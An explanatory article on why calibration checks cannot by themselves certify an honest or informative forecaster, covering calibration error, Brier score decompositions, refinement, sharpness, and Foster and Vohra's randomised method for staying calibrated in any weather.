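# Why calibration checks alone cannot certify an honest or informative forecaster

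## What a calibration check measures

A probability forecast is a forecaster's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow or a 20% chance that a central bank raises interest rates in March. Weather services, prediction markets, political analysts and AI systems all produce such forecasts, and the people who rely on them want to know which forecasters to trust. One of the most popular tests is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it used.

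People respect this test because good forecasters tend to pass it. But passing does not by itself show that a forecaster knows anything about the events or that it reports what it believes.

### Grouping forecasts by stated probability

A single forecast is very hard to judge. Foster and Vohra (2011) open *Calibration* by asking whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rained. One wet day cannot answer this, since it should rain on a quarter of such days. A calibration check therefore uses a long record, groups the days by stated probability, and compares each probability with the fraction of days in its group on which it rained.

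Take a forecaster who has made 20 rain forecasts and used only three different numbers.

| Stated probability | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Here one point lies on the diagonal, the 60% point is above it (it rained more often than the forecaster said), and the 80% point is below it.

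To turn the diagram into a single number, take the gap in each group and average the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the forecasts. This is the calibration error, which Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, writes in essentially this form:

K = Σ (n(p)/T) · |f(p) − p|

T is the number of forecasts, n(p) is the number of times the forecaster said p, and f(p) is the fraction of those times that the event happened. For the table, K = (10/20)·0 + (5/20)·0.20 + (5/20)·0.20 = 0.10, so the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by ten percentage points on average. Some authors average the squared gaps instead, which gives 0.02. The choice matters little, because if either version approaches zero, so does the other.

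The formula needs repeated numbers, but many forecasters never give the same probability twice. A statistical model may output 61.3% only once. The usual remedy is to sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency there. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE), now the usual measure of calibration in machine learning.

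The choice of bins can change the result of a calibration check. Suppose the record above were sorted into only two bins, one for forecasts below 50% and one for those above. The 60% days and the 80% days would fall together, with an average forecast of 70% and seven wet days out of ten. The error would drop from 0.10 to zero without any change in the forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, found the same problem in real data. They plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, in reliability diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. Their method chooses the bins from the data. It assumes that the frequency of rain should not fall as the forecast rises, and it pools neighbouring groups that break this order. In the table, it would pool the 60% and 80% days.

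Luck also affects the result of a calibration check. A forecaster who correctly gives a 60% chance of rain on each of five days will still see four or more wet days about a third of the time, so the gaps in the table are not much evidence of anything. Dimitriadis and colleagues add bands to their diagrams to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance. Hart's paper gives an idea of how long a record has to be. Suppose a forecaster knows the true chance of rain every day and rounds it to the nearest of ten values (5%, 15%, up to 95%). Rounding adds at most 0.05 to the calibration error, and over 1,000 days luck adds at most another 0.05 on average. Even this forecaster therefore needs about three years of daily forecasts before the average calibration error is guaranteed to be at most 0.10.

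Every calibration check uses only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. The examiner does not consider how the forecaster arrived at a probability or whether a better one was available.

### How calibration became a credential

The first long records of probability forecasts came from weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965 so that forecasters could express their uncertainty and users could act on it (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). In 1977, Murphy and Winkler showed that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Dawid observed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that people often considered calibration a minimal desirable property of a forecaster.

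Calibration is useful in practice because it spares people who rely on forecasts one kind of systematic error. Suppose covering a crop costs a grower $30, and rain on the uncovered crop would cost $100. Covering it saves money on average whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. If it rains on 40% of the days when the forecast is 20%, a grower relying on the forecast will leave the crop uncovered on days when covering it was the better bet.

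The check can also reveal real failures without a theory of expertise. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the predictions of political and economic pundits, and Foster and Vohra quote some of his results. Between 1985 and 2005, optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time. Pessimists did worse, giving probabilities of 70% to bleak scenarios that occurred 12% of the time.

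Machine learning researchers took up the idea in earnest after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old image classifier with a newer one. Such a classifier names what is in a picture and gives a confidence in its answer. It is calibrated if, for example, 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The old five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues argued that good confidence estimates help to "establish trustworthiness with the user", and people have used calibration in roughly that way since. They also found that adjusting the confidences after training with a single extra parameter, without changing the network itself, removed much of the problem on most of their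 datasets. So developers can greatly improve calibration without teaching the network anything new about pictures.

Tests of AI forecasters now often measure calibration. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report a ten-bin expected calibration error (ECE) for every model they test, arguing that users need to know whether they can take the probabilities at face value. They count three of eight forecasting benchmarks, including their own, as measuring calibration fully and two more as measuring it in part.

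### Dawid's theorem and the step that does not follow

The theoretical case for treating calibration as a credential comes from Dawid's paper. Its forecaster is a Bayesian, who holds a probability for everything that might be observed and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Dawid also requires the probabilities to be coherent, which means they obey the ordinary laws of probability, so nobody can combine bets at the forecaster's own odds in a way that guarantees the forecaster loses money. Each day the forecaster learns what happened and then forecasts the next day.

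An examiner can select some of the days and compare how often it rained on them with the average forecast for them. Any selection rule is allowed, provided that the decision to include a day depends only on what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. With hindsight, the examiner could pick only dry days, and every forecaster would fail. Dawid proved that if the rule never stops selecting days, the forecaster must assign probability one to the difference shrinking to zero. Selecting the days when the forecast was close to 30% gives the ordinary calibration check for that forecast. A coherent Bayesian is therefore certain that their own forecasts will be calibrated in the long run.

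The proof uses the daily error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected error is zero every day, whatever has happened before, because otherwise the forecaster would have stated a different number. The running total of errors therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and the average error approaches zero as the number of days grows.

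All of this holds according to the forecaster's own beliefs, which may be inaccurate. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is perfectly coherent and so expects to be perfectly calibrated, but will probably be wrong within a week. Dawid was uneasy about the result because it means a coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility of long-run miscalibration, however bad the record looks.

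If the forecaster's probabilities are the true ones, though, the forecasts will be calibrated, as the forecaster expects. Dawid extends this to a forecaster who starts out ignorant but gives weight to a range of models that includes the right one. Under weak conditions, this forecaster's probabilities approach the true ones as evidence accumulates, so both forecasters pass a calibration check if the record is long enough.

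Uninformed forecasters can also pass a calibration check, so how strongly a pass indicates that a forecaster is informed depends on how often uninformed ones fail. Suppose that half the candidates for a forecasting post are informed and that 95% of the informed ones pass. If only 10% of the uninformed ones pass, about 90% of those who pass are informed. If 95% of the uninformed ones pass too, half of those who pass are informed, the same share as among all candidates, so the examiner has learned nothing. Dawid's theorem concerns informed forecasters and does not limit how many uninformed ones pass. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who always stated the long-run frequency of rain would pass.

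### The Brier score

Most evaluators report a second number next to the calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/T) · Σ (c − a)²

Here c is the forecast for a given day, a is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over all T forecasts. Lower scores are better. In the table above, a dry day after a 20% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum and a wet day adds 0.64. The total over the 20 days is 4.00, so B = 0.20. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that says 50% every day scores 0.25. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes.

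A forecaster can be better calibrated than another but less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. It rained on nine of the 20 days, so the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) was 45%. A forecaster who had said 45% every day would have had a calibration error of zero, against 0.10 for the forecaster in the table, but a Brier score of 0.2475, against 0.20. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines the forecasts of several language models, warns that a lower ECE need not mean a lower Brier score.

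Conversely, a forecaster can be overconfident throughout and still earn a good Brier score by separating the events that happen from those that do not, as Wang and colleagues point out. A Brier score also means little without a baseline, because some sets of questions are easier than others. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecast built from base rates alone, to see whether the model adds anything. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, because the score also reflects how well a forecaster separates days when an event is more likely from days when it is less likely.

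### Honest and informative forecasters

The word "trustworthy" covers two distinct properties, honesty and informativeness. A forecaster is honest if it reports the probability it holds given everything it knows, and informative if its forecasts separate more likely cases from less likely ones.

A forecaster can be honest or informative without being both. A newcomer who knows only that it rains in a town on 30% of days, and forecasts 30% every morning, is honest but tells the residents nothing about any particular day. An experienced meteorologist who adds 20 percentage points to every forecast so that people will carry umbrellas is dishonest, but the forecasts are still informative because rain follows the higher ones more often than the lower ones, and a reader who worked out the habit could subtract the 20 points.

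Of the two, honesty is much harder to observe. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, follow the meteorologist Allan Murphy in distinguishing a forecast's "quality", its match with the weather, from its "consistency", its match with the forecaster's own best judgment. They examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in detail but could not assess consistency, because they did not know what the forecasters had thought. They add that this is typical. Outsiders have only the reported forecasts and the outcomes, so they have to infer the forecaster's judgment.

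A test can certify a forecaster as honest, or as informative, only if forecasters with that property usually pass and those without it usually fail, even if they know how the test works and want to pass it. A certificate of trustworthiness has to cover both properties. A calibration check would catch the meteorologist with the umbrellas, whose forecasts all run 20 points too high. But a forecaster can pass in at least four ways without being both honest and informative. It can repeat the base rate on every occasion. If it knows nothing, it can track its past errors and choose its next forecasts partly at random to cancel them, a method that Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 works whatever the weather does. If it knows a good deal, it can report something other than its real probability to offset the effect of bad luck on its record. If it wants to steer a reader, it can take cases it knows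 have different probabilities and give the average for all of them.

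## Forecasts that are calibrated and say nothing

The easiest way to pass a calibration check is to repeat the base rate, like the newcomer in the previous section who says 30% every morning. All the forecasts then fall into one group, and the observed frequency in that group is the base rate. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate.

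The same trick works in machine learning. Suppose an image classifier gets 90% of its answers right, and its developer replaces its confidence in every answer with 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) falls to zero, and accuracy stays at 90% because the answers do not change. Readers of a paper that reported only these two numbers could not detect the replacement, but the confidences would no longer help users decide which answers to check by hand. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes this trick and notes that many papers report accuracy and ECE as their main or only results.

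### Three forecasters in alternating weather

Foster and Hart illustrate the problem in *Calibeating* with a town where it rains every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster has spotted the pattern and gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. A third has also spotted the pattern but is timid, and says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days.

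| Forecasts (odd days / even days) | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The first two forecasters pass a calibration check. The timid one fails, since it always rains after a forecast of 75% and never after a forecast of 25%. Yet the timid forecaster is far more useful than the one who says 50%, whose forecast is the same on rainy and dry days. A resident who kept a diary for a few weeks would learn that "75%" means rain and "25%" means dry, and could then predict the weather perfectly from the timid forecasts.

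### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates these forecasters because it has two parts, and a calibration check measures only one of them. Take all the days on which a forecaster said p, and let f be the fraction of those days on which it rained. As before, a is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one. The forecaster's error on a given day, p − a, is the sum of p − f and f − a, so its square is

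(p − a)² = (p − f)² + 2(p − f)(f − a) + (f − a)²

Now average over the days in the group. The middle term disappears, because f is the average of the a's and the differences f − a therefore add up to zero. The last term averages f(1 − f), which is the variance of the weather within the group. Averaging over all the groups, with each weighted by its share of the days, gives

B = Σ (n(p)/T) · (f(p) − p)² + Σ (n(p)/T) · f(p)(1 − f(p))

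The first sum is the squared calibration error. The second is the refinement, which measures how mixed the weather is among days with the same forecast. Lower refinement is better. In the 20-day record from the previous section, the squared calibration error was 0.02 and the refinement was 0.18, which add up to the Brier score of 0.20.

Refinement depends only on how the forecaster groups the days, not on the numbers attached to the groups, so a forecaster who announced "red day" and "blue day" would have a refinement too. Foster and Hart show that refinement equals the lowest Brier score anyone could get by relabelling the groups. The timid forecaster's refinement is zero, since changing 75% to 100% and 25% to 0% would make every forecast perfect. The 50% forecaster has put all the days in one group, and no new label would lower the score.

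Foster and Hart therefore treat refinement as the mark of expertise. Suppose rain in a town nearly always lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who knows this can put days that follow the first day of rain in one group, where it rains 90% of the time, and days that follow the second in another, where it rains 10% of the time. The variance in each group is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a group that is half wet and half dry.

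In 1973, Allan Murphy split the score further:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is his name for the squared calibration error, so a low value is good. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, and a high value is good. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that all three terms come from comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. For the 20-day record, they are:

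- the forecasts as issued, with a Brier score of 0.20;
- the same forecasts with each number replaced by the observed frequency in its group, which score 0.18;
- the base rate of 45% every day, which scores 0.2475.

Reliability is the 0.02 that the forecaster lost by putting the wrong numbers on the groups. Resolution is the 0.0675 by which sorting the days could improve on the base rate's score. Uncertainty is the base rate's score, 0.2475, and 0.02 − 0.0675 + 0.2475 gives 0.20 again. A calibration check measures only reliability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could have any resolution from zero, if they always forecast the base rate, to 0.2475, if they are always right.

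A competent forecaster can have zero resolution. If rain really were a daily coin toss, 50% would be the best forecast anyone could give. A forecaster can also get a low Brier score without any expertise. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, forecasting 1% every day scores 0.0099. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, stress that the uncertainty term describes the questions, not the forecaster, and that a larger value leaves more room to improve on the base rate.

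The base rate can also be too weak a benchmark. A forecaster who says 60% throughout the wet season and 5% throughout the dry season has good resolution, but the forecasts give residents no information beyond what they could get from knowing the season. Siegert recommends comparing forecasters with the best forecast that is easily available. In his example, which uses 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, resolution fell by almost half when he replaced the long-run climate as the benchmark with a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature.

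When the questions are about different subjects, the base rate may not mean much. Merkle and Hartman studied a geopolitical tournament with hundreds of questions on elections, wars, markets and epidemics. A question can be worded as whether a government will fall or whether it will survive. The choice is arbitrary, but it changes the base rate and therefore the resolution. Merkle and Hartman therefore average the results over the different ways of matching up the answers.

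### Resolution in short records

Luck can make an uninformed forecaster appear to have resolution. Suppose rain is a coin toss and a forecaster picks probabilities at random from a list of ten, using each one on five of 50 days. The true resolution is zero, but some of the five-day groups will by chance be wetter than others, and the measured resolution will be 0.045 on average, nearly a fifth of the most it could be. If the forecaster never used the same probability twice, each group would be a single day, either wet or dry, and the measured resolution would be the highest possible.

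The same luck also raises the reliability term, so the errors cancel in the Brier score and only the split is misleading. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the usual formulas overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, while their estimate of resolution can be too high or too low. They proved that no split is free of bias, and proposed a new one with less bias. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the usual split also overstates the benefit of recalibration, and recommends better estimators.

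Another remedy is to avoid tiny groups. When there are nearly as many different forecasts as days, Siegert suggests estimating the observed frequencies with a smooth curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate their own versions of the three terms from the pooled groups in their reliability diagrams, and these are more stable than terms from arbitrary bins. On short records, even the Brier score can by luck be better for the base rate than for the true probabilities, a problem discussed in a later section.

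### Ranking calibrated forecasters

DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters by asking whether one could imitate the other. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on half the days and 20% on the rest, another gives 60% on half and 40% on the rest, and both are calibrated. The 80/20 forecaster can produce forecasts like the other's by rolling a die. On an 80% day, they say 60% with probability two-thirds and 40% with probability one-third, and on a 20% day they do the reverse. It will then rain on 60% of the days when they say 60%, because (2/3) · 80% + (1/3) · 20% = 60%. The 60/40 forecaster cannot imitate the 80/20 forecaster, because they do not know which of their 60% days are the other's 80% days.

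Of two calibrated forecasters, the one who can imitate the other is more refined and has the lower refinement score. Any calibrated forecaster can imitate one who gives the base rate every day, so the base-rate forecaster is the least refined. The most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right. A forecaster can give less refined forecasts without losing calibration, so one who wants to steer a reader can do this deliberately.

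The order does not rank every pair. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A cautious forecaster says 50% on 80% of days, 100% on another 10%, and 0% on the remaining 10%. A bolder one says 70% on half the days and 30% on the other half. Both are calibrated, and neither can imitate the other. A reader who has to guess each day whether it will rain is right 70% of the time with the bold forecaster and 60% with the cautious one. However, a reader who acts only when the chance of rain is above 80% gets no use from the bold forecaster, who never goes above 70%, but can act on the days when the cautious one says 100%.

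A strictly proper scoring rule ranks the forecasters in such cases by giving each a score. The Brier score slightly favours the cautious forecaster, at 0.20 against 0.21, although the reader who guesses every day would prefer the other. The scoring rules agree when one forecaster can imitate the other. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) extended Murphy's split to all strictly proper scores for events with finitely many outcomes, and proved that the forecaster who can imitate the other has at least as much resolution under every such score.

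A combination of good forecasts can also fail a calibration check. DeGroot and Fienberg note that the average of two calibrated forecasters need not be calibrated, and give the example of averaging the most refined forecaster with the least refined one. In the alternating weather, averaging the forecasts of 100% and 0% with a constant 50% gives 75% and 25%, the same numbers the timid forecaster gives.

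### Sharpness

Forecasts of quantities such as temperature or wind speed have the same problem. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes. For each one, they drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knew the state and gave the correct curve. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run spread of outcomes and gave the same wide curve every time.

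The standard check for such forecasts records where each outcome falls within the forecast curve. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the curve, a tenth in the next, and so on. Both forecasters passed this check, as did two others whose individual forecasts were biased in ways that cancelled out.

Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should aim to maximise sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, subject to calibration. The ideal forecaster expected 90% of outcomes to fall within a range about 3.3 units wide, compared with 4.7 for the climatological forecaster. For yes-or-no events, sharp forecasts are those close to 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster who says 0% or 100% at random is as sharp as possible, and sharpness has no value without calibration.

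For a calibrated forecaster of yes-or-no events, sharpness and resolution are equivalent. Among events given the same forecast, the observed frequency equals that forecast, so resolution is the variance of the forecasts. An examiner who is confident that a forecaster is calibrated can therefore judge how informative the forecasts are by how far they spread from the base rate.

### What calibration gives the user

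Calibration is still useful because it lets people use a forecast without studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who arrives in a new city and hears the chance of rain. The locals may have learned from experience which forecasts warrant an umbrella, but the traveller hasn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can carry an umbrella whenever the chance is above 70%, or above 20% if more cautious. The same rule will work in the next city and on a return visit to this one. If the forecasts are uncalibrated, what the traveller learned about the meaning of "70%" on the first visit might be out of date by the second.

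The same applies within a company, where one team often makes the forecasts and another acts on them. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated, so the team that ordered stock had learned to buy more than its forecasts indicated. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until that team adjusted. If both models had been calibrated, the switch would have been an easy improvement.

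Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, make this benefit exact. Suppose a user treats every forecast as the true probability and takes the best action for it. The user's regret is how much more they could have gained, on average, by using the best rule in hindsight for assigning an action to each forecast. Foster and Hart prove that this regret equals the calibration error when errors are measured in the user's own gains and losses. Forecasts are therefore calibrated in the long run exactly when every user whose possible gains and losses are bounded has no regret. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, similarly say that trusting the predictions is the best policy for turning them into actions when forecasts are calibrated. They add that full calibration becomes very hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes,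 and they study weaker versions that preserve some of this benefit.

The guarantee covers only rules based on the forecasts the user received. The grower from the previous section loses $100 if rain falls on an uncovered crop. The table shows the grower's average daily cost if rainy and dry days alternate, when covering the crop costs $30 and when it costs $20.

| Forecasts (odd days / even days) | Covering costs $30 | Covering costs $20 |
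|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | $15 | $10 |
| 50% / 50% | $30 | $20 |
| 75% / 25% | $15 | $20 |

With the 50% forecaster, the grower covers the crop every day. The only other rule a constant forecast allows is never covering, which would cost $50 a day, so the grower has no regret at either price. With the timid forecaster and a covering cost of $20, the grower also covers every day, because even a 25% forecast is above the 20% threshold above which covering saves money. The grower does have regret in this case, because covering only on the 75% days would have cost $10 a day instead of $20.

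When covering costs $20, the two forecasters are equally expensive. The grower can save $10 a day by learning what the timid forecaster's numbers mean, but there is nothing to learn from the 50% forecaster. Whatever covering costs, a grower who takes the forecasts at face value never does worse with the timid forecaster than with the calibrated 50% one, and often does better.

Miscalibration can do more harm than this, as it did when forecasts of 20% that were too low led the grower to leave the crop uncovered. Calibration prevents forecasts from misleading users in this way, but users may still lack useful information. Foster and Hart note that adding rules based on finer information to the comparison can raise regret but never lower it. A constant forecast is therefore compared only with rules that take the same action every day, which is the easiest comparison possible. When covering the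 crop costs $30, the 50% forecaster costs the grower $15 a day more than the perfect one. None of that counts as regret, because no rule based on "50%" alone could have saved it.

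## How a forecaster who knows nothing can stay calibrated

Repeating the base rate works only for a forecaster who knows it. In a town without weather records, or one whose climate is changing, a newcomer may have no idea how often it will rain. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that this newcomer can pass a calibration check whatever the weather, by choosing each forecast partly at random in a way that offsets past errors.

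Hart says that Foster and Vohra had a technical report out by 1991, but many journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

### The game against the rainmaker

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against an opponent who decides the weather. Hart calls this opponent the rainmaker. Nobody thinks such a person exists, but a method that succeeds against a rainmaker who is trying to ruin the forecaster's record will succeed in any weather. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, set out each day of the game in steps:

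1. The forecaster chooses a lottery over forecasts, such as a 1/4 chance of saying 25% and a 3/4 chance of saying 50%.
2. The rainmaker sees the lottery and sets the chance of rain, which can be 0%, 100% or anything in between.
3. The forecaster draws a forecast from the lottery. At the same moment, chance decides whether it rains.
4. Both players see the forecast and the weather.

When choosing the weather, the rainmaker knows the forecaster's method, every past forecast and today's lottery, and is missing only the forecast that the lottery will produce.

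According to the theorem, the forecaster has a method that works whatever the rainmaker does. For any level of calibration error above zero, however low, the probability that the forecaster's error is below that level approaches 100% as the days go by. This probability comes from the forecaster's own lotteries, since the theorem assumes nothing about the weather. Rain may follow a pattern or switch between patterns, and in Foster and Vohra's 2011 statement of the theorem, the weather may also depend on all earlier forecasts.

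### Why the forecaster has to randomise

If the forecaster does not randomise, the rainmaker can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. For example, if the forecaster keeps saying 30%, it rains every day until they switch to 60%, and then it stays dry. Every forecast below 50% is therefore more than 50 percentage points too low, and every other forecast is at least 50 points too high, so the calibration error is at least 0.5 however long the game lasts.

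Dawid and Oakes both published this argument in 1985. Oakes's paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, replied to Dawid's earlier theorem that a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated in the long run. The two results are compatible because every Bayesian who forecasts without randomising would be miscalibrated on some sequence of wet and dry days, but gives that sequence a probability of zero. The philosopher Gordon Belot points out that an examiner can expose the failure with a very crude check, which only splits the days into those with a forecast of at least 50% and those with a lower one.

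A rainmaker who knows the forecaster's method can set the whole sequence of weather in advance, without watching the forecasts. Anyone else who knows the method can work out the same sequence and so could forecast the weather perfectly.

Randomising defeats this strategy because the rainmaker has to choose the weather before the forecast is drawn. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide between 49% and 51%. The rainmaker wants rain after 49% and a dry day after 51%, but either choice will be wrong half the time. Making it rain every day also fails, because the forecaster can see the run of wet days and raise the forecasts. Foster and Vohra quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who said that nature can make one forecaster look bad more easily than it can make many look bad at once. A forecaster who randomises is in effect many forecasters. Each of them has some sequence of weather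 that would ruin their record, but if the forecaster mixes them well, no single sequence ruins most of them.

The forecaster can randomise over a very narrow range. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gave a method that only ever randomises between two neighbouring forecasts, so only the choice between those two is unpredictable. But the forecaster cannot announce the average forecast instead of randomising. Mannor and Stoltz (2010) point out in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* that this would make the method deterministic, and an adversary who chooses whether it rains could then defeat it.

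### Hart's proof

Hart found a short proof of the theorem in 1995, during a lecture by Foster. It begins with an easier game, in which the rainmaker reveals their strategy first. Even if the strategy involves randomness and reacts to past forecasts, a forecaster who knows it can calculate the chance of rain each day. The forecaster announces this chance, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values, as in the earlier example with ten.

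As before, rounding and luck both add to the calibration error. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N). Over n days with the same forecast, luck makes the number of wet days differ from the expected number by at most ½√n on average. The total over all N forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses them equally often, on T/N days each, and it is then

N · ½ · √(T/N) = ½√(NT)

Dividing by T gives ½√(N/T) as luck's contribution to the calibration error. If the game lasts T = N³ days, this equals 1/(2N), the same as the contribution from rounding, so the expected calibration error is at most 1/N.

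So the forecaster has a good reply to any strategy the rainmaker reveals. But the theorem requires a single strategy that works against every rainmaker, without the forecaster knowing which one they face. This is a much stronger claim, and it does not normally follow from the first. Hart compares this to the fact that every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children.

Suppose two people each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. If the first player knows which side the second favours, she can win at least half the time by showing that side, but she can also win half the time without knowing, by tossing her coin. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, extends this to every game between two opponents in which each has finitely many plans and may choose among them at random. Any result a player can guarantee when told the opponent's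 strategy, whatever it is, she can also guarantee without being told.

The forecasting game meets these conditions because it has a fixed number of days and a fixed list of allowed forecasts. Since the forecaster has a calibrated reply to every rainmaker, the minimax theorem implies that one random strategy is calibrated against all of them. As with a reply to a single given rainmaker, N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N.

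This proves that a strategy exists but does not identify it. The forecaster cannot use the reply from the easier game, because it depends on the true chance of rain. There are also too many possible plans to search. In Foster and Vohra's version of the proof, a plan assigns a forecast to every possible weather history. A ten-day game has 1,023 such histories, counting the empty one on the first morning. With eleven allowed forecasts, there are 11^1023 plans, a number with more than 1,000 digits.

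### A method that repairs the record

Foster and Hart found a method simple enough to carry out with pencil, paper and dice. It uses the gap for each forecast x, which is the number of wet days after that forecast minus the number there should have been:

G(x) = (wet days after forecast x) − x · (days with forecast x)

A positive gap means that it rained more often than the forecaster said. Take a forecaster who uses only five forecasts and has this record after 24 days:

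| Forecast | Days used | Wet days | Wet days expected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 25% | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 100% | 5 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The sizes of the gaps add up to 6, so the calibration error is 6/24 = 0.25. To keep all the gaps small, Foster and Hart track the sum of their squares. If the forecaster says c and the weather is a (1 for rain, 0 for none), the gap at c changes by a − c, and the sum of squares changes by

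2 · G(c) · (a − c) + (a − c)²

The last term adds at most 1 a day, or t after t days. A forecaster who says 50% every day while it rains every day has a sum of squares of t²/4, which is much larger than t in a long record. The last term is therefore negligible, and the product G(c)(a − c) is what matters. It is negative when today's error and the accumulated gap have opposite signs, and positive when today's error widens the gap.

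If some forecast has a gap of exactly zero, the forecaster uses it, and the product is zero whatever the weather. An unused forecast has a gap of zero, so the forecaster tries each number in the first few days.

Otherwise the forecaster looks for two neighbouring forecasts, the lower one with a positive gap and the higher one with a negative gap. Such a pair always exists. The frequency of rain cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so the gap at 0% cannot be negative and the gap at 100% cannot be positive, and the sign must change from plus to minus somewhere between them. The forecaster then chooses between the two neighbours at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

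In the table, the gap changes sign between 25% and 50%. It is three times as large at 25% as at 50%, so the forecaster says 25% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. The next table gives the product G(c)(a − c) for each combination of forecast and weather.

| Weather | Forecast 25% (chance 1/4) | Forecast 50% (chance 3/4) | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.5 · 0.75 = 1.125 | −0.5 · 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.094 |
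| No rain | 1.5 · (−0.25) = −0.375 | −0.5 · (−0.5) = 0.25 | 0.094 |

The expected product is the same whether or not it rains, so the rainmaker cannot make it worse. If the forecaster had said 25% without a lottery, the rainmaker could have made it rain and raised the product to 1.125, twelve times as much.

The remaining 0.094 comes from the distance between the two forecasts. It equals the chance of saying 25% times the gap there times the distance, or 1/4 · 1.5 · 0.25. If the neighbouring forecasts were one percentage point apart and had the same gaps, this amount would be less than 0.004. A finer list of forecasts therefore gives a better record in the long run.

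Foster and Hart get a sharper guarantee by replacing each gap in the method with the difference between the observed frequency and the forecast. In the first table this difference is +0.25 for the 25% forecast and −0.10 for the 50% forecast, so the forecaster would say 25% with probability 2/7 instead of 1/4. With forecasts spaced 1/N apart, the expected calibration error in the long run is at most 1/(2N). That is 0.125 for the five forecasts in the table and 0.005 for a forecaster who uses whole percentages. No method can guarantee a smaller error with the same list of forecasts, since the true chance of rain might always lie halfway between two of them.

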